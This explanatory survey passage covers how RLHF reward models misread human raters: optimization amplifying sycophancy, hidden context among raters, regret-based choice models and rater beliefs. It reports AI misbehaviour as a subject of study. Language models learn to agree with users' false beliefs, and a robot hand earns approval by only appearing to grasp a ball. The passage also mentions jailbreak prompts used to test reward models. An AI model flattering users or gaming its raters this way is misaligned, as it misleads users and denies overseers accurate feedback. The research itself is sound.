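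Training can then turn a small advantage in score into a large change in behaviour. Under the usual training objective, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales. Here η is the strength of optimization, which rises as the penalty falls. (Shapira and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with raters' rationality.)

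Suppose correcting the myth makes an answer better by 1, but raters value agreement at 1.5, so the reward model scores every answer that agrees 0.5 higher than one that corrects. Suppose also that the language model agrees with the myth 20 percent of the time before training.

| Strength of optimization (η) | How often the language model agrees with the myth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 5 | 75% |
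| 10 | 97% |

Raters would choose the answer that agrees with the myth only 62 percent of the time, yet strong optimization makes the language model agree almost always. If the model had never agreed with the myth before training, there would be nothing to amplify. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in how often it agrees is proportional to the share of agreeing answers multiplied by the share of correcting ones, so a model that already gives the same kind of answer every time will hardly shift.

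A developer who checks only average scores could misjudge the effect of strong optimization. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 99 percent of agreeing answers score 0 and 1 percent score 10. Corrections have the higher average, and weak optimization (η = 0.1) makes them more common. At η = 1, the few agreeing answers that score 10 get so much weight that agreement becomes more common instead.

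### Testing and correcting the tilt towards agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested these predictions by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. The user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one by asking "Are you sure?" For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

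The reward models were then used to pick the best of several answers from a language model. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The scores therefore predict whether optimization will increase or reduce sycophancy, whatever caused the scores.

The experiment doesn't measure how often raters favour agreement. No raters took part, and a reward model may score an agreeing answer higher because it lacks the relevant facts. A 2024 analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which Shapira and colleagues cite, gives better evidence about raters. It found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

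Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the tilt is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since she is likely to hold the belief expressed in the prompt. Developers could test this by giving some of the same pairs to other raters.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that endorse a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the language model more sycophantic. In the goldfish example it is 0.5, which exactly cancels the learned advantage and keeps agreement at 20 percent. But corrections were truly better by 1, so training on the true reward would have reduced agreement below 20 percent. The penalty prevents further harm from the omitted factor but does not recover the reward that the factor distorted. It also requires reliably detecting when an answer endorses a false belief, which is difficult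 when the endorsement is only implied. The researchers did not train a model with the penalty to test it.

### The state the rater is in

A rater's own condition may be an omitted factor. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who spend hours on distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They offer a plan for testing this hypothesis and acknowledge that they have no data showing that it happens. The evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mostly from content moderation, which is different work from comparing chatbot answers, although some of the same companies and people may do both.

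Their argument about averaging holds whether or not the hypothesis is true. If raters' states vary independently around a stable centre, they act as extra noise, like the mood that affected the choice of poems. If a share $f$ of judgments comes from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$, the overall probability rises by $f\delta$, and collecting more judgments does not reduce that increase. In one of their illustrations, $f$ is 20 percent and $\delta$ is 15 points, so an even split becomes 53 to 47. The reward model then scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher. At an optimization strength of $\eta = 10$, that difference would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3.

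Raters who work under the same conditions may also change together. For groups of $n$ raters whose judgments have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent judgments falls by a factor of

$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so the average from 1,000 raters is only about as precise as one from 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the 3-point shift, and checking whether raters agree won't reveal it, since strained raters may agree very well.

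Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether raters' preferences drift during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts. If preferences stay stable after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and language model, the hypothesis loses support. The most direct test is whether a rater's preference for validating answers grows with her exposure to disturbing prompts. This test requires records of individual raters, which outsiders rarely have. Outsiders can look for unusually validating answers in finished language models, but this is weaker evidence because a company may have wanted a warm tone.

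### Asking about one factor at a time

When the developer suspects a particular factor, a well-chosen comparison can separate it from the rest. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, do this for a robot that has learned from imperfect demonstrations. A person showing the robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid a laptop but neglect how close the cup comes to people. The robot sorts the features on its list into those she taught well, those she neglected and those that don't matter for the task. It bases this on how much each feature varies across her demonstrations and on a language model's estimate of which features are relevant.

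The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero, and treats the weights of the neglected ones as unknown. It then picks pairs of paths whose comparison would tell it most about the unknown weights. Before each question, it can also tell the person which feature to pay attention to. The choice model reflects this by replacing the single β with a separate one for each feature:

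$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\,\big(\phi_l(A)-\phi_l(B)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_l$ measures feature $l$ along a path, and $w_l$ is its weight in the reward. If $\beta_l$ is 0, the person ignored that feature when she answered, so her choice gives no evidence about its weight. With a single β for all features, the robot would have to treat her neglect of one feature as carelessness about all of them.

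In simulations, after five questions, the true reward of the paths the robot ranked highest was 13.0 percent higher than for a robot that started from the uncorrected demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, correcting the starting beliefs and telling people what to focus on each improved the inferred reward significantly (p < 0.001 for both), and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. But the researchers told the robot which features were neglected, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify them itself.

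If people attend to only one factor, such as the distance between the cup and a person, their answers contain no information about how to weigh it against others, such as the danger to the laptop. In simulations with one neglected factor, the advantage of the instructions peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named factor, and another preferred to balance all of them.

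A developer could use the same idea to measure how much raters value length, by asking them to compare an answer with a padded copy that adds no information. If they pick the padded copy 88 percent of the time, the padding is worth about 2 at β = 1. Removing this amount from the long answer's score would show that the accurate answer is better by 1 after all. The estimate may be too high, because the formula exaggerates the gap between near-copies, as it did with the misspelled poem. The method also works only for factors someone has thought to list. Merker and colleagues' robot can ask about its distance from people because distance is already one of its features, but the robot that misread a push away from a person's body had no such feature to ask about.

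## Raters who weigh different things

When raters share a taste for long answers, it biases their choices in the same direction. Raters may also want different things, and most datasets don't record who wanted what. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as who the rater is, her mood, or the instructions she was following.

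One example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This helps most customers slightly but badly hurts the students who need the grant.

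### A mild majority against a strong minority

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A by 2, the other 40 percent prefer answer B by 5, and β is 1 for everyone. The majority picks A 88 percent of the time and the minority less than 1 percent of the time. In the pooled data, A wins with probability

$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-5) \approx 0.53$$

The fitted reward is therefore about 0.12 higher for A, even though B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8.

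The minority's strong feelings count for little because a probability can't fall below zero. If these raters preferred B by 50 instead of 5, A's share would drop only from 53.1 to 52.8 percent. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) derives a general version of this result for normally distributed data. The usual fit recovers a weighted average of the raters' preferences, in which each rater's weight is the average variance of her choices, $p(1-p)$. The variance is 0.105 for a rater who prefers one answer by 2 and 0.007 for one who prefers it by 5, so raters with strong preferences have the least influence.

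### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what happens with more than two options. If the data contain every pair equally often, the loss is lowest when, for every option $a$,

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big) = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the fitted reward. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ against all the options, and the right side is the number $a$ gets. The left side rises with $\hat r(a)$, so the fitted rewards must rank the options by their average win rate. This is the Borda count, a voting rule. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, it favours broad acceptability over depth of support.

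Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups of raters who compare summaries.

| Summary | Utility to group 1 | Utility to group 2 | Utility to group 3 | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

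The medium summary gets the highest fitted reward although its average utility is the lowest. Its lead in reward is tiny, so only very strong optimization would make a language model write medium summaries nearly all the time.

As with circular preferences, the result depends on which comparisons the developer collected. In another of their examples, half the raters value answers X, Y and Z at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average utility, regardless of how often Z is sampled. If Z makes up 2 percent of the sampled answers, Y gets a higher fitted reward than X, but at 4 percent X gets the higher one. This happens because X beats Z more often than Y does, so more comparisons with Z raise X's fitted reward relative to Y's.

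Hidden context doesn't always change how options are ranked. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted rewards still rank options by average utility if the context adds independent noise of the same kind to every option, as mood did with the goldfish poems. Aouad and colleagues show that if raters' utilities vary symmetrically around the average, the answer most raters choose in a pair also has the higher average utility. They therefore look for the reward that gets the fewest choices wrong, instead of using the Bradley–Terry loss. With simulated raters modelled on real people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. It wouldn't help in the example of A and B, where utilities don't vary symmetrically and most choices still go to A.

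No method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons. If everybody preferred A by 0.12, the comparisons would produce the same 53 percent as the two groups above, but A would have the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for raters who never err, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any choice model in which probabilities change continuously with reward.

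### One noisy rater or two camps

Every rater in the data chooses much less randomly than the pooled choices suggest. An analyst who knew that the majority preferred A by 2 and assumed that everyone agreed would estimate β at about 0.06, as if the choices came from one very noisy rater.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how repeated questions separate the two cases. Two raters drawn at random from the mixed population disagree about 50 percent of the time, but a single rater who answers the question twice gives different answers only 13 percent of the time on average. With a single kind of noisy rater, both figures would be 50 percent. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, if the two answers are independent, the difference between the two rates is exactly half the variance of raters' average choices, where A counts as +1 and B as −1.

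An even split can also arise because raters have no preference and the interface forces them to pick. Repeating the question doesn't reveal this, but letting raters abstain or mark a tie does. Saravanan and colleagues suggest asking for more information where many raters abstain, personalizing where differences between raters persist, and treating the remaining disagreement as noise. They tested this only on data generated from their own model.

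### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden context without repeats. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation $s$, and

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

This is Thurstone's model with a different spread for each answer. The spread should be wide where raters' choices depend on something missing from the reward model's input.

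They tested it on HH-RLHF, in which half of the comparisons record the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. Mixing the two halves hides which criterion the rater was using. The answers' content explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the mixture. The method had therefore detected the hidden criterion without being given any information about it.

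The researchers also used jailbreak prompts, which are worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The distributional model in this table assigns a probability to each score in a fixed list.

| Reward model | Training comparisons | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
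| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of an answer's range, so an answer that some raters would strongly reject gets a low score. The improvement came from this caution, since the average score did worse than the standard model. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on any of these scores. A cautious score would also penalize harmless answers that divide raters.

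A wide spread doesn't show why raters differ, and it can also come from ordinary noise. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) described detection as the method's main use. A developer who sees a wide spread should look at the data and try to record more of the context.

### Collecting more than anonymous choices

Later research is mostly about what extra information would make average utility recoverable. Shirali and colleagues find that two comparisons from each rater are enough for an approximate correction, because they help show how much preferences vary between raters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that a developer who can weight individual raters' labels can make ordinary RLHF fit any weighted average of their preferences. If the labels are anonymous, an exact fit can produce at most one result.

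*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) keeps the choices anonymous but also uses how long each one took. It assumes a psychological model in which people decide faster when their preference is stronger. The minority that prefers B by 5 would then answer quickly, which would reveal how strong their preference is. However, raters also answer quickly when the texts are short or when they aren't reading them, so the method needs a way to rule out those explanations.

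### The consistent dissenter

Joint estimation of rewards and reliabilities assumes that all raters share the same rewards, so hidden context undermines it also. Suppose one answer in every pair is more helpful by 2. Nine raters, each with β = 1, judge which answer is more helpful, and a tenth always picks the more harmless one. Because the nine supply most of the choices, the estimated rewards follow helpfulness. The table adds a careless rater for comparison.

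| Rater | Picks the more helpful answer | Gives the same answer twice | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 88% | 79% | 1 |
| The tenth, if the safer answer is more helpful in half the pairs | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| The tenth, if the safer answer is more helpful in a fifth of the pairs | 20% | 100% | −0.7 |
| A careless rater who picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The tenth rater is the most consistent but gets the lowest β. If her β is 0, the analyst ignores her choices. If it is −0.7, the analyst reverses them, so the estimated reward of a dangerous answer goes up every time she rejects it. If nine raters judged harmlessness and one judged helpfulness, the helpfulness rater would look unreliable instead.

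Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use such signed reliabilities to train simulated robots. They note that the method assesses each expert against the reward model's current ranking. When reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, the method found the right direction in about 99 percent of their synthetic settings. But the dissenters in those settings were wrong by design, so the success rate doesn't show how the method would rate someone with different values. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which estimates the reliability of people judging emotions, likewise cautions that its estimates do not independently measure accuracy.

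Rating the reliability of each comparison instead of each rater still penalizes raters who weigh different things. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) assumes that most comparisons are reliable and concentrates its penalty on the minority that don't fit. If one rater in ten weighs different things from the other nine and makes a tenth of the comparisons, many of that rater's choices will be in that minority.

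Repeated items distinguish the tenth rater from the careless one, although both can have an estimated β of 0, because only the tenth rater answers them consistently. Her consistency shows that she follows some stable rule, but the rule need not be a value, since someone who always picks the shorter answer is just as consistent.

### Different readings of "helpful"

Raters can also disagree because they understand the question differently. Suppose a user writes that her goldfish has died. One answer explains the likely cause, another consoles her, and a third lists what to do before buying another fish. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater could pick a different answer and make the same choice again a week later.

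Repeats would therefore show lasting differences between these raters, and the rule proposed by Saravanan and colleagues would lead to personalization. But if the raters only read the instructions differently, personalization would preserve a misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the instructions in that case, and representing the disagreement only if it reflects different values. To find out which, they suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the criterion, or testing statistically whether groups of raters respond differently to particular items.

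A developer could also ask separately which answer is more informative, more supportive and more actionable. If the raters then agree on each, they had been answering different questions before. They may still disagree about which quality matters most to someone whose goldfish has died, and clearer wording can't settle that. Telling everyone that "helpful" means "informative" would produce agreement only because the developer had chosen which quality matters.

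### Whether to average, represent or remove disagreement

Shirali and colleagues argue for averaging when one system must serve everyone. Choices reveal each group's rewards only up to a constant, so a rule such as "maximize the reward of the worst-off group" can give different results depending on the constants the analyst picks. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this dependence, and they see no good reason to give people unequal weights.

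Standard training with RLHF can fall well short of the best achievable average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies the worst case and finds a better guarantee for Nash learning, which looks for a system whose answers would win at least half the time against any rival system's. RLHF's shortfall had no upper limit when the compared answers weren't drawn independently.

Averaging requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which choices alone don't allow. The minority in the first example could have β = 1 and prefer B by 5, or β = 2.5 and prefer B by 2. If they prefer B by only 2, A has the higher average utility, by 0.4. Knowing which rater made each choice doesn't settle which is true, so the case for averaging relies on assuming that everyone is equally noisy.

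Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves also raise a moral objection to averaging. It gives full weight to strong preferences, which helps the students who need the Pell Grant but also gives more influence to people with extreme views. Borda count limits that influence, but raters can still manipulate the result. A rater who wants answer A to win can vote against its closest rival, B, even when she prefers B to the answer it is compared with. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such strategic labelling and the erasure of rare but important preferences among the known failures of Borda count that RLHF may inherit.

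In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) want developers to choose the voting rule openly, and construct training losses that correspond to rules other than Borda count. Others would keep the disagreement visible instead of settling it with a vote. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that even methods designed for diverse raters can hide disagreement if they reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

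The case for removing disagreement between raters is strongest when the disagreement comes from mistakes. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that standard training treats a vote of 3 to 2 like a vote of 5 to 0. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, estimate how reliably each rater reports it, and train on the most probable one. Contested comparisons count for less, but never less than half as much as a unanimous one. They describe the true preference as a statistical summary, not the only correct answer, but it still becomes the training label. If 60 percent of equally reliable raters choose A, the label doesn't record that 40 percent chose B. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks, but these scores don't show whose preferences the labels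 left out.

Removing raters can also change what counts as unbiased. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) studies the algorithm behind Community Notes, which uses volunteers' ratings to decide which fact-checking notes appear on the social network X. The algorithm is meant to separate a note's quality from its political slant. In the paper's example, a left-leaning note has a quality of 0.8 and a right-leaning note 0.6, and three reviewers have positions of −0.5, 0 and 2 on a scale from left to right. If the analyst treats position 1 as neutral instead of 0, the qualities become −0.2 and 1.6, but the model predicts the same ratings, so the analyst can't tell from the ratings which note is better.

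The algorithm places its neutral point partway towards the average reviewer, who is at 0.5 here. Removing the reviewer at 2 as too extreme would move the average to −0.25 and the neutral point to the left, but judging that reviewer too extreme already assumes where neutral is.

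## Raters who judge by what they expect the system to do

Two raters with the same values can still choose differently if they expect the system to do different things next. When raters compare two clips of behaviour, developers usually apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the total reward within each clip, called the partial return. This model omits what the rater expects to happen after the clip ends.

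Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also judge a clip by where it leads. In one of their examples, two clips show a car moving fast near a brick wall. The first clip stops just before the car hits the wall. In the second, a car that was about to crash swerves and is only scraped. Suppose a car loses 5 points for a crash, 2 for a scrape and none for anything else. The first car has lost nothing when its clip ends and the second has lost 2 points, so at β = 1 the usual model predicts that a rater will prefer the first clip 88 percent of the time, although most people would surely prefer the second.

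### Regret

Knox and colleagues propose that raters compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. (In the studies described earlier, regret was what a robot lost by acting on an inferred reward.) Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from situation $s$ onwards. If chance plays no part, a clip ξ that starts in $s_0$, collects the reward $R(\xi)$ and ends in $s_{\text{end}}$ has

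$$\text{regret}(\xi) = V^*(s_0) - \big(R(\xi) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

The rater then picks clip A over clip B with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A))\big)$.

| | Best possible total from the start | Reward collected | Best possible total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Second car | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The second car was already in trouble when the clip began, and it did as well as it could, so the regret model predicts that the rater will prefer it 99 percent of the time.

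Chance complicates this, because a bad decision can turn out well. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, and the formula above would also give her credit for her luck. The general version of regret therefore looks at decisions instead of results:

$$\text{regret}(\xi) = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the average total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards. If lottery tickets lose money on average, buying one has the same regret whether or not it wins.

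The two models agree when both clips start from the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

### What people's choices show

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues needed people whose rewards they knew. They taught online participants a game in which a delivery van on a grid earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move costs $1 or $2, and some squares have a coin that adds $1 or a roadblock that subtracts $1. The final data contain 1,812 choices that 50 people made between short clips.

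The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 percent for the option the person chose, so the advantage is small, and both models left most of the variation unexplained. More direct evidence that people looked ahead comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return, where people still tended to pick the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3).

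With about 180 choices or more, the rewards inferred under either model always led to nearly perfect driving, but with about 90 or fewer, those inferred under the regret model did so more often.

However, the instructions told people that the goal was to maximize the van's earnings, which may have encouraged them to think about where each clip was heading. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognize the best behaviour. The researchers deliberately made this hard in their game, and it would be harder still for a rater watching a system better at the task than she is.

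Regret also has a theoretical advantage over partial return. Suppose the van loses 1 point with every move, so it should hurry to its destination. If someone adds 2 points to the reward for every move, the van gains 1 point each time and should avoid arriving for as long as it can. Raters who judge by partial return would make the same choices between clips of equal length under both rewards, because the extra points cancel. Their choices would differ if they judged by regret, and Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of such choices reveals the best behaviour. The clips that rank highest are exactly those with zero regret, and these show which actions are best in each situation.

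This proof holds even for raters who never err. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10 points, and the alternative is a certain 0. Such a rater who looks only at results ranks winning above the safe option and losing below it whether the prize is 9 points or 11, even though the gamble is worth taking only at 11. A rater who judges by regret would prefer the gamble at 11 and the safe option at 9, whether the gamble won or lost.

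### Advantages mistaken for rewards

An action's advantage is its regret with the sign reversed:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The advantage is 0 for the best action in a situation and negative for any worse one. If the van loses 1 point for each move, moving towards the destination and moving away both have a reward of −1. But moving towards it has an advantage of 0, while moving away has an advantage of −2, because the van wastes that move and needs another to undo it.

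Suppose raters judge by regret, but the developer assumes that they judge by partial return. Training fits a score to each step so that the sums predict the raters' choices, and the scores that do this are the advantages. The developer mistakes them for rewards and trains a system to maximize them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that this does little harm if the scores are exact. The best action in every situation scores 0 and nothing scores higher, so a system that maximizes its total score will always choose the best action. Learning is also easier, because each score already shows whether the action was a good one. They suggest that this is why assuming partial return works so well in practice, even though it describes people poorly.

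Learned advantages contain errors, though. Suppose the van gets a score of 0.1 for each of four moves around a block and 0.2 for the turn that leads to its destination, after which every correct move scores 0. A van that always takes the highest-scoring action will make the turn, but one that maximizes its total score will circle the block forever, because each lap adds 0.4. Knox and colleagues prove that the two methods can differ only if the best action's score is not 0 in some situation. They recommend taking the action with the highest advantage, which also avoids the computation that reinforcement learning requires.

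Even exact advantages can't replace rewards when the environment changes. If someone closes a road, a move that used to lead away from the destination may become the best one. The raters still want the same thing, but the old advantages would penalize that move.

In RLHF for chatbots, raters usually compare single answers, and developers train the language model as if the conversation ended there. Suppose a user says her goldfish has stopped eating. One answer guesses at the cause, and the other asks how large the tank is. A rater may pick the question because it will lead to better advice later. If the learned score is an advantage, it already includes that later benefit, so the developer can maximize it one answer at a time. Knox and colleagues point out that if the score is a reward, maximizing it this way assumes that the rest of the conversation has no value.

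### How good should the rater assume the system is?

The regret model assumes that raters imagine perfect behaviour after the clip. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that raters should often expect less. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. Suppose the cliff road is worth 10 if the car stays on it, the long road is worth 6, and falling is worth −100. A rater who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road. But if the trained car falls 10 percent of the time, the cliff road is worth −1 on average. The cliff road is better only if the chance of falling is below about 3.6 percent.

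Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace perfect behaviour in the regret model with π, the behaviour the rater expects from the system after training. Each action's advantage becomes $Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, which is positive when the action is better than what she expects the system to do.

The ideal belief for raters to hold about the system is defined as one that leads to the best possible system at the end of training, given the clips they compare. If the comparisons are unlimited and free of error, and the system can learn and carry out any behaviour, raters should assume that it can behave perfectly. Otherwise they should judge by the best behaviour that training can achieve. This is hard to apply, since even the developer doesn't know in advance how good the system will become.

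The paper also gives an upper bound on the damage from a wrong belief in a simple case. If error-free raters compare single actions, and their belief about one action's value is wrong by δ, the trained system loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where γ is the discount on later rewards. For δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 20.

The researchers simulated a robot crossing a grid with two cliff squares near the goal. A fixed share of the robot's moves was random. A simulated rater made her choices based on what she assumed that share to be, and her assumption could be right or wrong. The table gives the robot's average total reward after training.

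| Share of random moves assumed by the rater | Robot with 0% | Robot with 10% | Robot with 30% | Robot with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

An accurate belief gave the best result for three of the four robots. For the fourth, which made 10 percent of its moves at random, assuming no random moves worked better. In this grid, at least, overestimating the robot was safer than underestimating it. Assuming perfection worsened the result by no more than about 1 point, while assuming that a flawless robot would make random moves worsened it by more than 4.

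Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about a system's ability affect real raters. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. After quality checks, each group had 46 people.

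People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you picked one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who had seen the crashes was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that they were less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people said they were extremely confident in.

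The crash video lowered people's opinion of the car, judging by GPT-4's scores of their written comments. But it may also have reminded them how bad crashes are, and so changed the weight they gave to safety. A choice model that adjusted only their beliefs about the car would then get their preferences wrong. The paper recommends telling raters about a system's known limitations and showing them the latest version's behaviour as training proceeds.

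### When the rater is wrong about what happened

Raters can also misunderstand the behaviour they have just watched. In a 2017 experiment, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but seemed to be holding it. People approved, so the robot was rewarded for appearing to grasp the ball.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the approval to what the rater believed she saw. If the developer knows that she thought the hand was holding the ball, her approval is good evidence that she wants the ball held. They describe behaviour by a list of features, such as whether the hand holds the ball and whether it lifts it. If $w_k$ is the value the rater places on feature $k$, $f_k$ is how much of it was really there and $b_k$ is how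 much she believes was there, then

$$\text{true value} = \sum_k f_k w_k \qquad\qquad \text{her score} = \sum_k b_k w_k$$

The developer knows her scores and, by assumption, her beliefs, and has to work out the values.

Suppose every video makes the rater believe that the hand both held and lifted the ball, and she scores each one 6. Holding could be worth 4 and lifting 2, or holding 1 and lifting 5, so the developer can't tell how much she would value holding without lifting. One more video could settle this, if she believes that the hand held the ball without lifting it and gives the video a 4. This calculation works even if her beliefs about every video are false. If holding and lifting always occur together, the first score is enough.

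Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the scores determine the true value of all possible behaviour if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater believed she saw. This condition can hold even when raters see only part of what happened, as long as the developer knows how they fill in the rest.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* represented a rater's belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody could write down for a real task. A list of features is more manageable, but the developer still has to know which features the rater uses. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace the rater's if it can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that hers allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model. But a richer model has more unknown values, so determining them generally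 takes more varied beliefs.

The work is purely theoretical, and its main difficulty is finding out what raters believe. Suppose the developer thinks a rater mistook a near miss for a grasp, but she recognised the near miss and approved of it as progress. Her score is the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from it that they have credited the wrong behaviour. Asking raters to describe what they saw would help, though a rater may not mention everything that affected her score.

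### Changing the rater instead of the model

Developers could also keep a simple choice model and get raters to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to do this with the delivery game. They showed raters each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate one of the two, or changed only the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage raters to judge by partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage them to judge by regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

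The table shows how many choices matched an error-free version of the intended model. In one experiment, people trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a spaceship game.

| Change | Intended model | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on the screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
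| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Wording of the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect, but developers couldn't do this in practice because it requires knowing the true rewards. Training worked well for partial return. People already followed regret fairly closely without training, so training had less room to help there. In the spaceship game, training had no effect on regret, perhaps because people were tired, since those who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate.

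The effect of wording was modest and hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleports, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people count luck as well as good decisions. Instead, it significantly increased their agreement with the regret model, which ignores luck.

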